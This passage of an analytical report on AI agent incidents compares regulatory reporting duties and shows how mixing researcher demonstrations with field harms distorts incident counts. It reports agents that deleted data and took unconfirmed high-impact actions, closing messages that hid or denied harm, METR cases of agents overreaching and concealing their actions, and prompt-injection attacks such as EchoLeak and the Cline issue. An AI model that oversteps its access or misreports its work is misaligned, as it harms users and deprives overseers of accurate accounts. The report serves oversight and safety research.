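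The "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use the data, must notify its data protection authority of that breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. If the risk is high, the controller must usually tell the people affected as well. It might reasonably decide that the risk is low if a known researcher saw one message, kept no copy and can prove it. That decision would be harder to justify if the researcher had downloaded and stored medical files. In either case, the controller must keep an internal record of the breach.

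For a business assistant such as Copilot, the customer is usually the controller, and the vendor processes data on its behalf. A vendor that discovers a breach must tell the customer without undue delay, and the customer then decides whether to notify the authority. One attack on a shared service can therefore produce hundreds of notifications from different companies, or none if the vendor does not detect it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting notifications to high-risk breaches, which would remove many researcher cases from regulators' files.

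The GDPR also applies to failures with no attacker. If an agent like Replit's deleted the only copy of a European company's customer records, the loss would be a breach. The Asana bug could have been one too if the projects it exposed contained personal data. Of the laws in the table, the GDPR is the most likely to cover an ordinary mistake by an office agent.

### The American laws

SB 53 was written for disasters involving the most powerful models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

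- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a category that requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

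The first three require far more harm than any case described so far has caused. The fourth covers risk, even if no one has been harmed, but it concerns deception by the model, so an email that tricks Copilot does not qualify. Even the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents would have qualified only under the fourth, if at all.

New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, so an attack on an office assistant that falls outside California's law will almost certainly fall outside New York's too. The main difference for reporting is that New York will give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days.

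CIRCIA covers a broader range of companies, but its reporting requirements are not yet in effect. Congress passed the Act in 2022, and CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent its final version to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November. The proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most organizations, though federal civilian agencies already have to report.

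Under the proposal, an incident must actually endanger information or a system, not just in theory. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) quotes the phrase "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority". The incident must also be substantial, for example by causing a serious loss of confidentiality or disrupting operations. The Act excludes events that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. A test that a hospital commissions clearly fits this exclusion. A researcher the owner did not ask has a weaker claim, unless a public invitation to look for flaws counts as a specific request.

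### Three test events

Applying each law to the same three events shows how the laws differ. In all three, an attacker exploits the same flaw in an AI assistant for general office work, which has business customers in Europe and the United States. In the first, a researcher steals planted data from their own account. In the second, the researcher's attack also reaches other people's data, and the researcher reports it at once. In the third, a criminal steals one company's email.

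| Law | Researcher's own account | Other people's data | Theft of one company's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No, because the assistant is not high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | Probably not | Uncertain, depending on the severity of the harm and the model's part in it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Not as an exploited flaw, possibly as a severe incident | Yes, if the assistant is part of a covered product |
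| GDPR | No | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Yes, in almost every case |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | No |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | No | Only if the loss is substantial and the good-faith exclusion does not apply | Yes, if the company is covered and the loss is substantial |

A demonstration on the researcher's own account does not have to be reported to a regulator, however severe the flaw, because none of these duties depends on a severity score. If a researcher reaches other people's data, the GDPR could require the vendor's customer to report a breach, while the vendor that made the mistake might have nothing to report.

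The email theft produces the most reports, though mainly under laws that have little to do with AI. Laws written for AI mostly require reports of serious harm, and the theft of one company's email may fall below their thresholds. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of exploitation and of severe incidents, which are judged by risk. Under the GDPR, whether a breach must be reported depends on the risk it creates. CIRCIA covers only incidents that put a system or its data in actual danger.

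Some events involving real attackers would also fall outside the reporting requirements. If a filter blocks a hostile email before the assistant reads it, the vendor has no breach or exploited flaw to report. No one has to report the hidden instructions that researchers found on thousands of web pages until one of them works. Even the theft of about $174,000 through Grok and Bankrbot might not have been reportable. It involved no obvious loss of personal data, Bankrbot was an online service, and the AI Act sets no minimum loss for serious harm to property.

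### What reports depend on, and who can read them

Each of these duties starts when a company learns of something. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a customer's complaint or a media report starts the reporting period just as the company's own discovery does, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). But the law firm adds that manufacturers do not have to search their older products for past exploitation. A vendor with detailed logs may find reportable attacks that a vendor with poor logs would miss. If the gap in Copilot's audit log hid a theft, the customer would not have known of a breach to report.

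Incident reports usually stay confidential. California exempts them from its public records law and will instead publish an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. CIRCIA protects reports from disclosure under the federal freedom of information law, and data protection authorities do not normally publish the breach notifications they receive. The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish decisions that find a company broke the rules or that make a company's commitments binding, but not the incident reports that may lead to those decisions.

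The Cyber Resilience Act does more for the people at risk, because it requires a manufacturer that becomes aware of an exploited flaw or a severe incident to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Microsoft's decision not to tell customers about the audit-log flaw would still have been lawful, since nobody had reliable evidence that a malicious actor had used it. But a vendor that learns attackers have exploited a flaw in a covered product can no longer fix it on its own servers without telling users.

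The forms also affect what regulators can learn about agents. In November 2026 CISA added questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats to its voluntary form. An email that manipulates an assistant partly resembles social engineering, but it deceives a program rather than a person. Unless a form includes a question about whether an AI agent was involved, officials must search the written descriptions to find such cases.

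### The case for reporting hazards

The strongest reason to require reports of flaws without victims is that reports made only after harm come too late to serve as a warning. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious-incident reporting as an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns early. Yet the definition of a serious incident requires that someone has already suffered one of the listed harms. The Commission also wants to align its reporting with the OECD's monitor, which labeled nine researchers' findings as incidents even though Article 73 would not cover them.

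*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. EchoLeak is a hazard in the paper's terms, and a hostile email that reached a customer's Copilot but extracted no data would be a near miss.

In the 39 days when Cline did not act on Adnan Khan's private reports, a regulator that had also received them could have pressed the company for a fix or contacted other projects with similar agents. A shared register might also have shown that Michael Bargury had apparently disclosed the audit-log flaw a year before Zack Korman did, and someone might then have asked Microsoft why it was still there.

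Reports from several kinds of people can also fill gaps. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% filed by others. When an AI assistant is attacked, the vendor has the server logs, the customer knows which files matter, and the researcher understands the attack, so none of them has all the information alone.

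The first objection is the volume of reports. During the CIRCIA consultation, companies warned that a broad definition would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). VulnCheck's figures for ordinary software support this concern. In the first half of 2026, a duty to report every published flaw would have produced about 70 times as many reports as a duty to report only newly exploited ones. AI agents could make this worse, because a tester can generate many variations of one attack. A separate notification for each of the 8,648 successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition, for example, would not be useful.

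A rule could partly solve that problem by requiring one report for each flaw that a vendor confirms in a released product, and excluding failures in laboratory tests. The Agent Incident Registry contains 285 disclosures and demonstrations from more than four years, a number a regulator could handle. But the Registry is incomplete, and a legal duty would also require vendors to report flaws that they now fix without disclosing.

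The risk that reported flaws will reach attackers is a harder problem. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that the new EU platform will hold details of exploited flaws that may have no fix, which makes it an attractive target for spies and criminals. Authorities can delay passing on a report when sharing it more widely would be too dangerous. Adding flaws that nobody has exploited would increase the danger, because criminals already know about at least some of the exploited ones but may not know about the others. Aviation offers less guidance here because a report of a prompt injection can help someone repeat it, while a report of a worn engine part doesn't help anyone wear out another engine.

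Companies may also report less if they fear punishment. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it. The Commission's draft guidance gives Article 73 both purposes. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers. Wei and Heim's study excludes attacks by outsiders, but the same fear could lead a software vendor to dispute a researcher's finding or discourage testing.

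The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of exploited flaws, and from December 2027 it will also let anyone report other flaws and near misses voluntarily. A compromise that goes further would be to require vendors to report confirmed flaws in their agents after fixing them, along with which logs they searched for signs of an attack. This would expose much less than a register of unfixed flaws, and it would let others check what a vendor means by "no evidence of exploitation". The requirement would need a time limit because some fixes are slow, and a vendor that never finished a fix would otherwise never have to report the flaw. Microsoft, for example, took about eight months to patch CoSnitch.

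## How the mix distorts frequency and severity

If vendors had to report every confirmed flaw, the public record would gain many events without victims, even if attackers did nothing new that year. The Registry and ROGUE-AI publish enough figures to calculate how these additions change the apparent number, causes and severity of incidents. Unrecorded real-world harm also distorts the counts, but it does not offset the surplus of demonstrations.

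### How extra research changes the Registry's totals

The Registry's 285 disclosures and research demonstrations include only five with realized harm, while its 202 field records include 179. Suppose researchers had published k times as many findings, with the same small proportion of harmful ones, while nothing changed in the field. The share of records with realized harm would then be:

(179 + 5k) / (202 + 285k)

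| Disclosures and demonstrations | Field events | Total | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (k = 0) | 202 | 202 | 179 | 89% |
| 285 (k = 1, the actual Registry) | 202 | 487 | 184 | 38% |
| 570 (k = 2) | 202 | 772 | 189 | 24% |
| 1,140 (k = 4) | 202 | 1,342 | 199 | 15% |

Every row contains the same 202 field events, but doubling the research raises the total by 59% and lowers the share from 38% to 24%. A reader could wrongly conclude from the total alone that agent incidents had become more frequent, or from the share alone that they had become much less harmful.

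The share can also hide a real increase. If field events and research both doubled, 368 of 974 records would involve harm. The share would still be 38%, even though harmful field events had risen from 179 to 358. Kumar and colleagues chart the share for each year but interpret its changes as shifts in the mix, not as a trend in risk.

Shares of news coverage, such as those in the OECD study of media trends, have a similar weakness. They must add up to 100%, so the share about privacy failures could fall even as those failures become more common.

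### Which causes look important

The mix also affects which cause of incidents looks most important. Wang and colleagues attribute 41% of their eligible incidents to untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection. That figure combines 85% of demonstrations on shipped products, 11% of the incidents from vendor evaluations and threat reports, and 3% of the incidents with harm in the wild.

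| Cause | All 199 eligible incidents | 72 incidents with harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 82 (41%) | 2 (3%) |
| Unchecked authority | 27 (14%) | 21 (29%) |
| Goal overreach | 27 (14%) | 10 (14%) |
| Wrong target | 25 (13%) | 23 (32%) |
| Instruction disregard | 8 (4%) | 7 (10%) |
| Other causes | 30 (15%) | 9 (13%) |

"Wrong target" means the agent acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount. "Unchecked authority" means it took a high-impact step that would have required confirmation or a limit in a human process. Together, the two causes account for 44 of the 72 harmful field incidents.

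A company that set its priorities by the middle column would probably spend most on filters for hostile text, while one that used the right-hand column would focus on limiting what agents can access and asking a person to confirm destructive actions. The right-hand column is not a reason to remove the filters, since prompt injection may cause little harm partly because vendors already defend against it.

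Researcher demonstrations add almost nothing to the count of ordinary agent mistakes, however common those mistakes are. Only one of the 89 demonstrations had no attacker, probably because researchers look for ways to attack a product and have less reason to publish a case of an agent deleting the wrong folder.

### What the growth figures hide

ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77, accounting for 64 of the 73 additional incidents, or 88%. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. A reader who saw only the totals might still blame attackers for the increase, because they were involved in more than half of all the incidents.

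Comparing ten months of 2026 with all of 2025 understates the growth. At the same monthly pace, 2026 would end with about 71 incidents involving an attacker, 42% more than in 2025, and about 92 without one, about seven times as many as in 2025.

Of the 90 failures with no attacker, 62 harmed someone in the wild. Nearly all of the others came from vendors' own evaluations, so part of the growth could reflect companies publishing more about their tests.

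That cannot explain all of it. The catalogue has only 13 failures with no attacker from 2025, so at least 49 of the 62 harmful ones must come from 2026. The number of recorded harmful failures of this kind therefore rose to at least 3.7 times its 2025 level. But if people ran ten times as many agents in 2026, the risk per agent could still have fallen.

### Why severity scores and losses cannot be added

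Demonstrations and field events usually involve different kinds of harm. Of the 76 prompt injections that researchers demonstrated, 44 (58%) disclosed data. Of the 72 harmful incidents in the field, 10 (14%) disclosed data and 32 (44%) involved lost data. Combining the two groups makes data theft look like the main problem, although the most common harm documented in the field is deletion.

Disclosure is still serious. Backups can sometimes restore deleted data, as at Replit, but they cannot make disclosed data secret again. The field figures may also understate disclosure, because an owner soon notices a missing database but may not notice that files were copied, since the originals remain in place.

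The mix also combines two different measures of severity. A demonstrated flaw has a potential severity, such as Microsoft's score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, while a field event has an actual loss, such as the roughly $174,000 in tokens taken through Grok and Bankrbot.

To compare the severity of a researcher's demonstration with that of real-world exploitation, an analyst would need to know how likely attackers were to use the demonstrated flaw before the vendor fixed it. For a flaw that could cost victims $10 million, a 1% chance of exploitation gives an expected loss of $100,000, and a 0.1% chance gives $10,000. Without a reliable estimate of that chance, the expected loss could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

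Average severity scores can also mislead. Suppose a database rates every record from 0 to 10, scoring demonstrations by the harm they could cause and field events by the harm they caused. If demonstrations average 9 and field events average 4, the Registry's mix of records would give an overall average of 6.9. Doubling the number of demonstrations would raise it to 7.7.

These ratings are invented, but the average will rise whenever the added demonstrations score above the existing average. The extra research that lowers the share of harmful records from 38% to 24% could therefore also make incidents look more severe on average.

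Even actual losses are hard to add up. Wang and colleagues cite two news articles about the same mistaken cryptocurrency transfer, one with a value of $250,000 in its headline and the other with $442,000. Totals also depend on whether they include money and data that the owner later recovered. Some losses, such as 200 deleted emails and a stolen token for publishing software, have no common unit. A catalogue can avoid false precision by listing each loss in its own unit, before and after recovery.

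### Real harm that the counts miss

Some real events never enter the counts because nobody notices the harm, nobody reports it publicly, or nobody connects it with an agent.

Users can miss harm if they rely on an agent's closing message. In ROGUE-AI's simulations, this message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%). Real users may check the results themselves, so these percentages do not measure how much harm goes unnoticed in practice.

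METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, METR found elements of both overreach and deception, and it defines deception as steps to avoid detection or conceal actions. The list can only include cases that someone noticed, so it may leave out similar ones.

Catalogues built from prominent reports seem to leave out many everyday failures that users notice but that never become news. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Hasan and Biswas, who searched 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and identified 547 operational safety failures. ROGUE-AI, by contrast, contains only 90 eligible incidents with no attacker, across all types of agent. The gap is only rough evidence, because the two counts follow different rules and a GitHub issue may be one user's unverified account of a failure that did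 little damage.

The Registry's curators also searched in English and relied on the AIID's English summaries for some events reported in other languages. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track agent incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Systematic tracking could reveal events that victims and journalists never see.

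An incident can be wrongly attributed to an AI agent or to human error. The deletion of the Swedish television show was removed from ROGUE-AI's verified incidents because the broadcaster found that human error had caused it. In another case that Wang and colleagues cite, press reports blamed an Amazon Web Services outage on an AI coding tool, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be partly right if the tool had permissions it should not have had.

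Kumar and colleagues measured how much such judgments matter. Of the 380 records in which they decided that the AI system itself had acted, 33% involved realized harm. That share ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how the debatable cases are classified.

There is no simple way to estimate how many events are missing. Biologists can estimate an animal population by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next. Kumar and colleagues rule out a similar calculation from the Registry's 115 duplicates among 602 candidates because their sources overlap and are not random samples. A famous incident appears in many sources and a theft that few people noticed may appear in none, so a large overlap could make the collection look more complete than it is.

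### Why the two errors do not cancel

Suppose agents are involved in 500 harmful events in a year and a catalogue records 200 of them. If it also contains 300 harmless demonstrations, its total of 500 happens to equal the true number of harmful events. The table shows the effect of a single change.

| Situation | Actual harmful events | Recorded harmful events | Demonstrations | Catalogue total |
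|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Harm doubles | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Researchers publish twice as much | 500 | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Detection improves from 40% to 80% | 500 | 400 | 300 | 700 |

The total rises by only 40% when harm doubles, but by 60% when researchers publish more and harm does not change. The match at the start was a coincidence, because the number of demonstrations depends on researchers' work, while the number of recorded victims depends on logs, public reports and the catalogue's search.

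Even if extra demonstrations offset unreported incidents and the total came out right, it would still include the wrong incidents. An extra demonstration of prompt injection does not make up for an unreported deletion, because the two have different causes and need different remedies. The demonstration also does not help estimate what victims lost.

Counting demonstrations separately would show the increase in research, but not whether harm doubled or detection improved, since either would produce 400 recorded harmful events. To tell which happened, readers need to know how incidents were found for the catalogue and whether the search methods or the available evidence changed.

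### What aviation does with voluntary reports

The best argument for counting demonstrations is that they can warn people before anyone is harmed. A catalogue limited to events with victims would have had nothing to list during the 27 days between Adnan Khan's first report to Cline and the attack.

Aviation has long used reports of events that caused no accident. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA marked the system's 50th anniversary in April 2026 with *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*.

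NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the system's origins partly to an October 1974 incident at United Airlines. The incident foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United had shared the information only within the company.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts to organizations that could act on them. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on closed pavement and move it nearer the runway edge so pilots would not mistake the area for one in use. A single good report can justify such a change even if the hazard is rare.

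NASA does not use the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. NASA's *Cockpit Resource Management (CRM) Issues* (2009), a set of reports with notes on their use, explains that the several thousand altitude deviations reported each year could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. It also warns that near collisions may appear more common in one area only because pilots there know more about the reporting system. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises against using the reports to determine trends in general but considers them very effective for finding hazards and precursors of accidents.

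For example, NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The 39% fall in 2020 was probably due much more to the pandemic's effect on air travel than to any improvement in safety.

Voluntary reports can at least set a minimum. In NASA's own hypothetical example, if it received 881 reports of aircraft leaving their assigned track, it could be fairly confident that at least 881 such events had happened. The total number of records in a mixed catalogue of agent incidents does not set a minimum for harmful events. The Registry's 184 records of realized harm are a reasonable minimum if the labels are correct, but its total of 487 records is not.

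Aviation also keeps different kinds of events apart. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, ASRS sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board for investigation instead of processing them. Agent catalogues could keep kinds of events apart by using separate columns. Excluding disclosures and demonstrations would remove the warnings they provide, along with the Registry's five research records that involved real consequences. It would also raise the share of harmful records to 89%, which could give the false impression that almost every problem with an agent ends in harm.

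NASA tried a separate survey to measure how often safety events happen. It asked pilots about these events and about their flight hours and number of flights, so that analysts could calculate rates (National Academies, *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service*, 2009). *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that reviewers still advised against using the results to measure rates or trends, because the data were unreliable.

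### A format for reporting agent incidents

A useful record would state separately whether someone demonstrated an attack, whether a real attacker attempted one, whether it succeeded, whether a real party suffered harm, and whether the event had no attacker. "None known" is a better entry than "no" when the evidence is incomplete. The record should also give the unit counted, the search method and, if known, the denominator.

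| Field | EchoLeak, 2025 | Replit deletion, 2025 | Cline attack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Yes, on the live product | Not applicable | Yes, the first step, on a copy of the project |
| Attempted | None known | Not applicable | Yes, through a hostile issue title |
| Exploited | None known | Not applicable | Yes, someone used a stolen token to publish software |
| Harmed | None known | Yes, one customer's live database, later recovered | Yes, Cline and an unknown number of users |
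| No attacker | No, the flaw requires one | Yes | No |
| Unit counted | One flaw | One deletion | One attack, including the later release |
| Search method | Aim Labs' tests and Microsoft's statement, with the extent of Microsoft's search unknown | The customer's posts and confirmation by Replit's chief executive | Public GitHub archives, accounts by Khan and Cline, and download counts |
| Denominator | Unknown, though more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024 | Unknown number of agent sessions | Unknown number of issues that the agent processed |

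The table contains three events, of which two involved a demonstration, one involved an attempt, one involved an exploitation, two involved harm, and one had no attacker. These counts add up to seven because the categories overlap, so a catalogue's total should never be their sum.

The Registry could adopt most of this format, because it already counts realized harm separately for disclosures, demonstrations, attacks and failures with no attacker. A summary would also need to name the unit and the search method, and state that the denominator is unknown. The curators would have to separate attempts from successful exploitation, which the Registry currently puts in one class.
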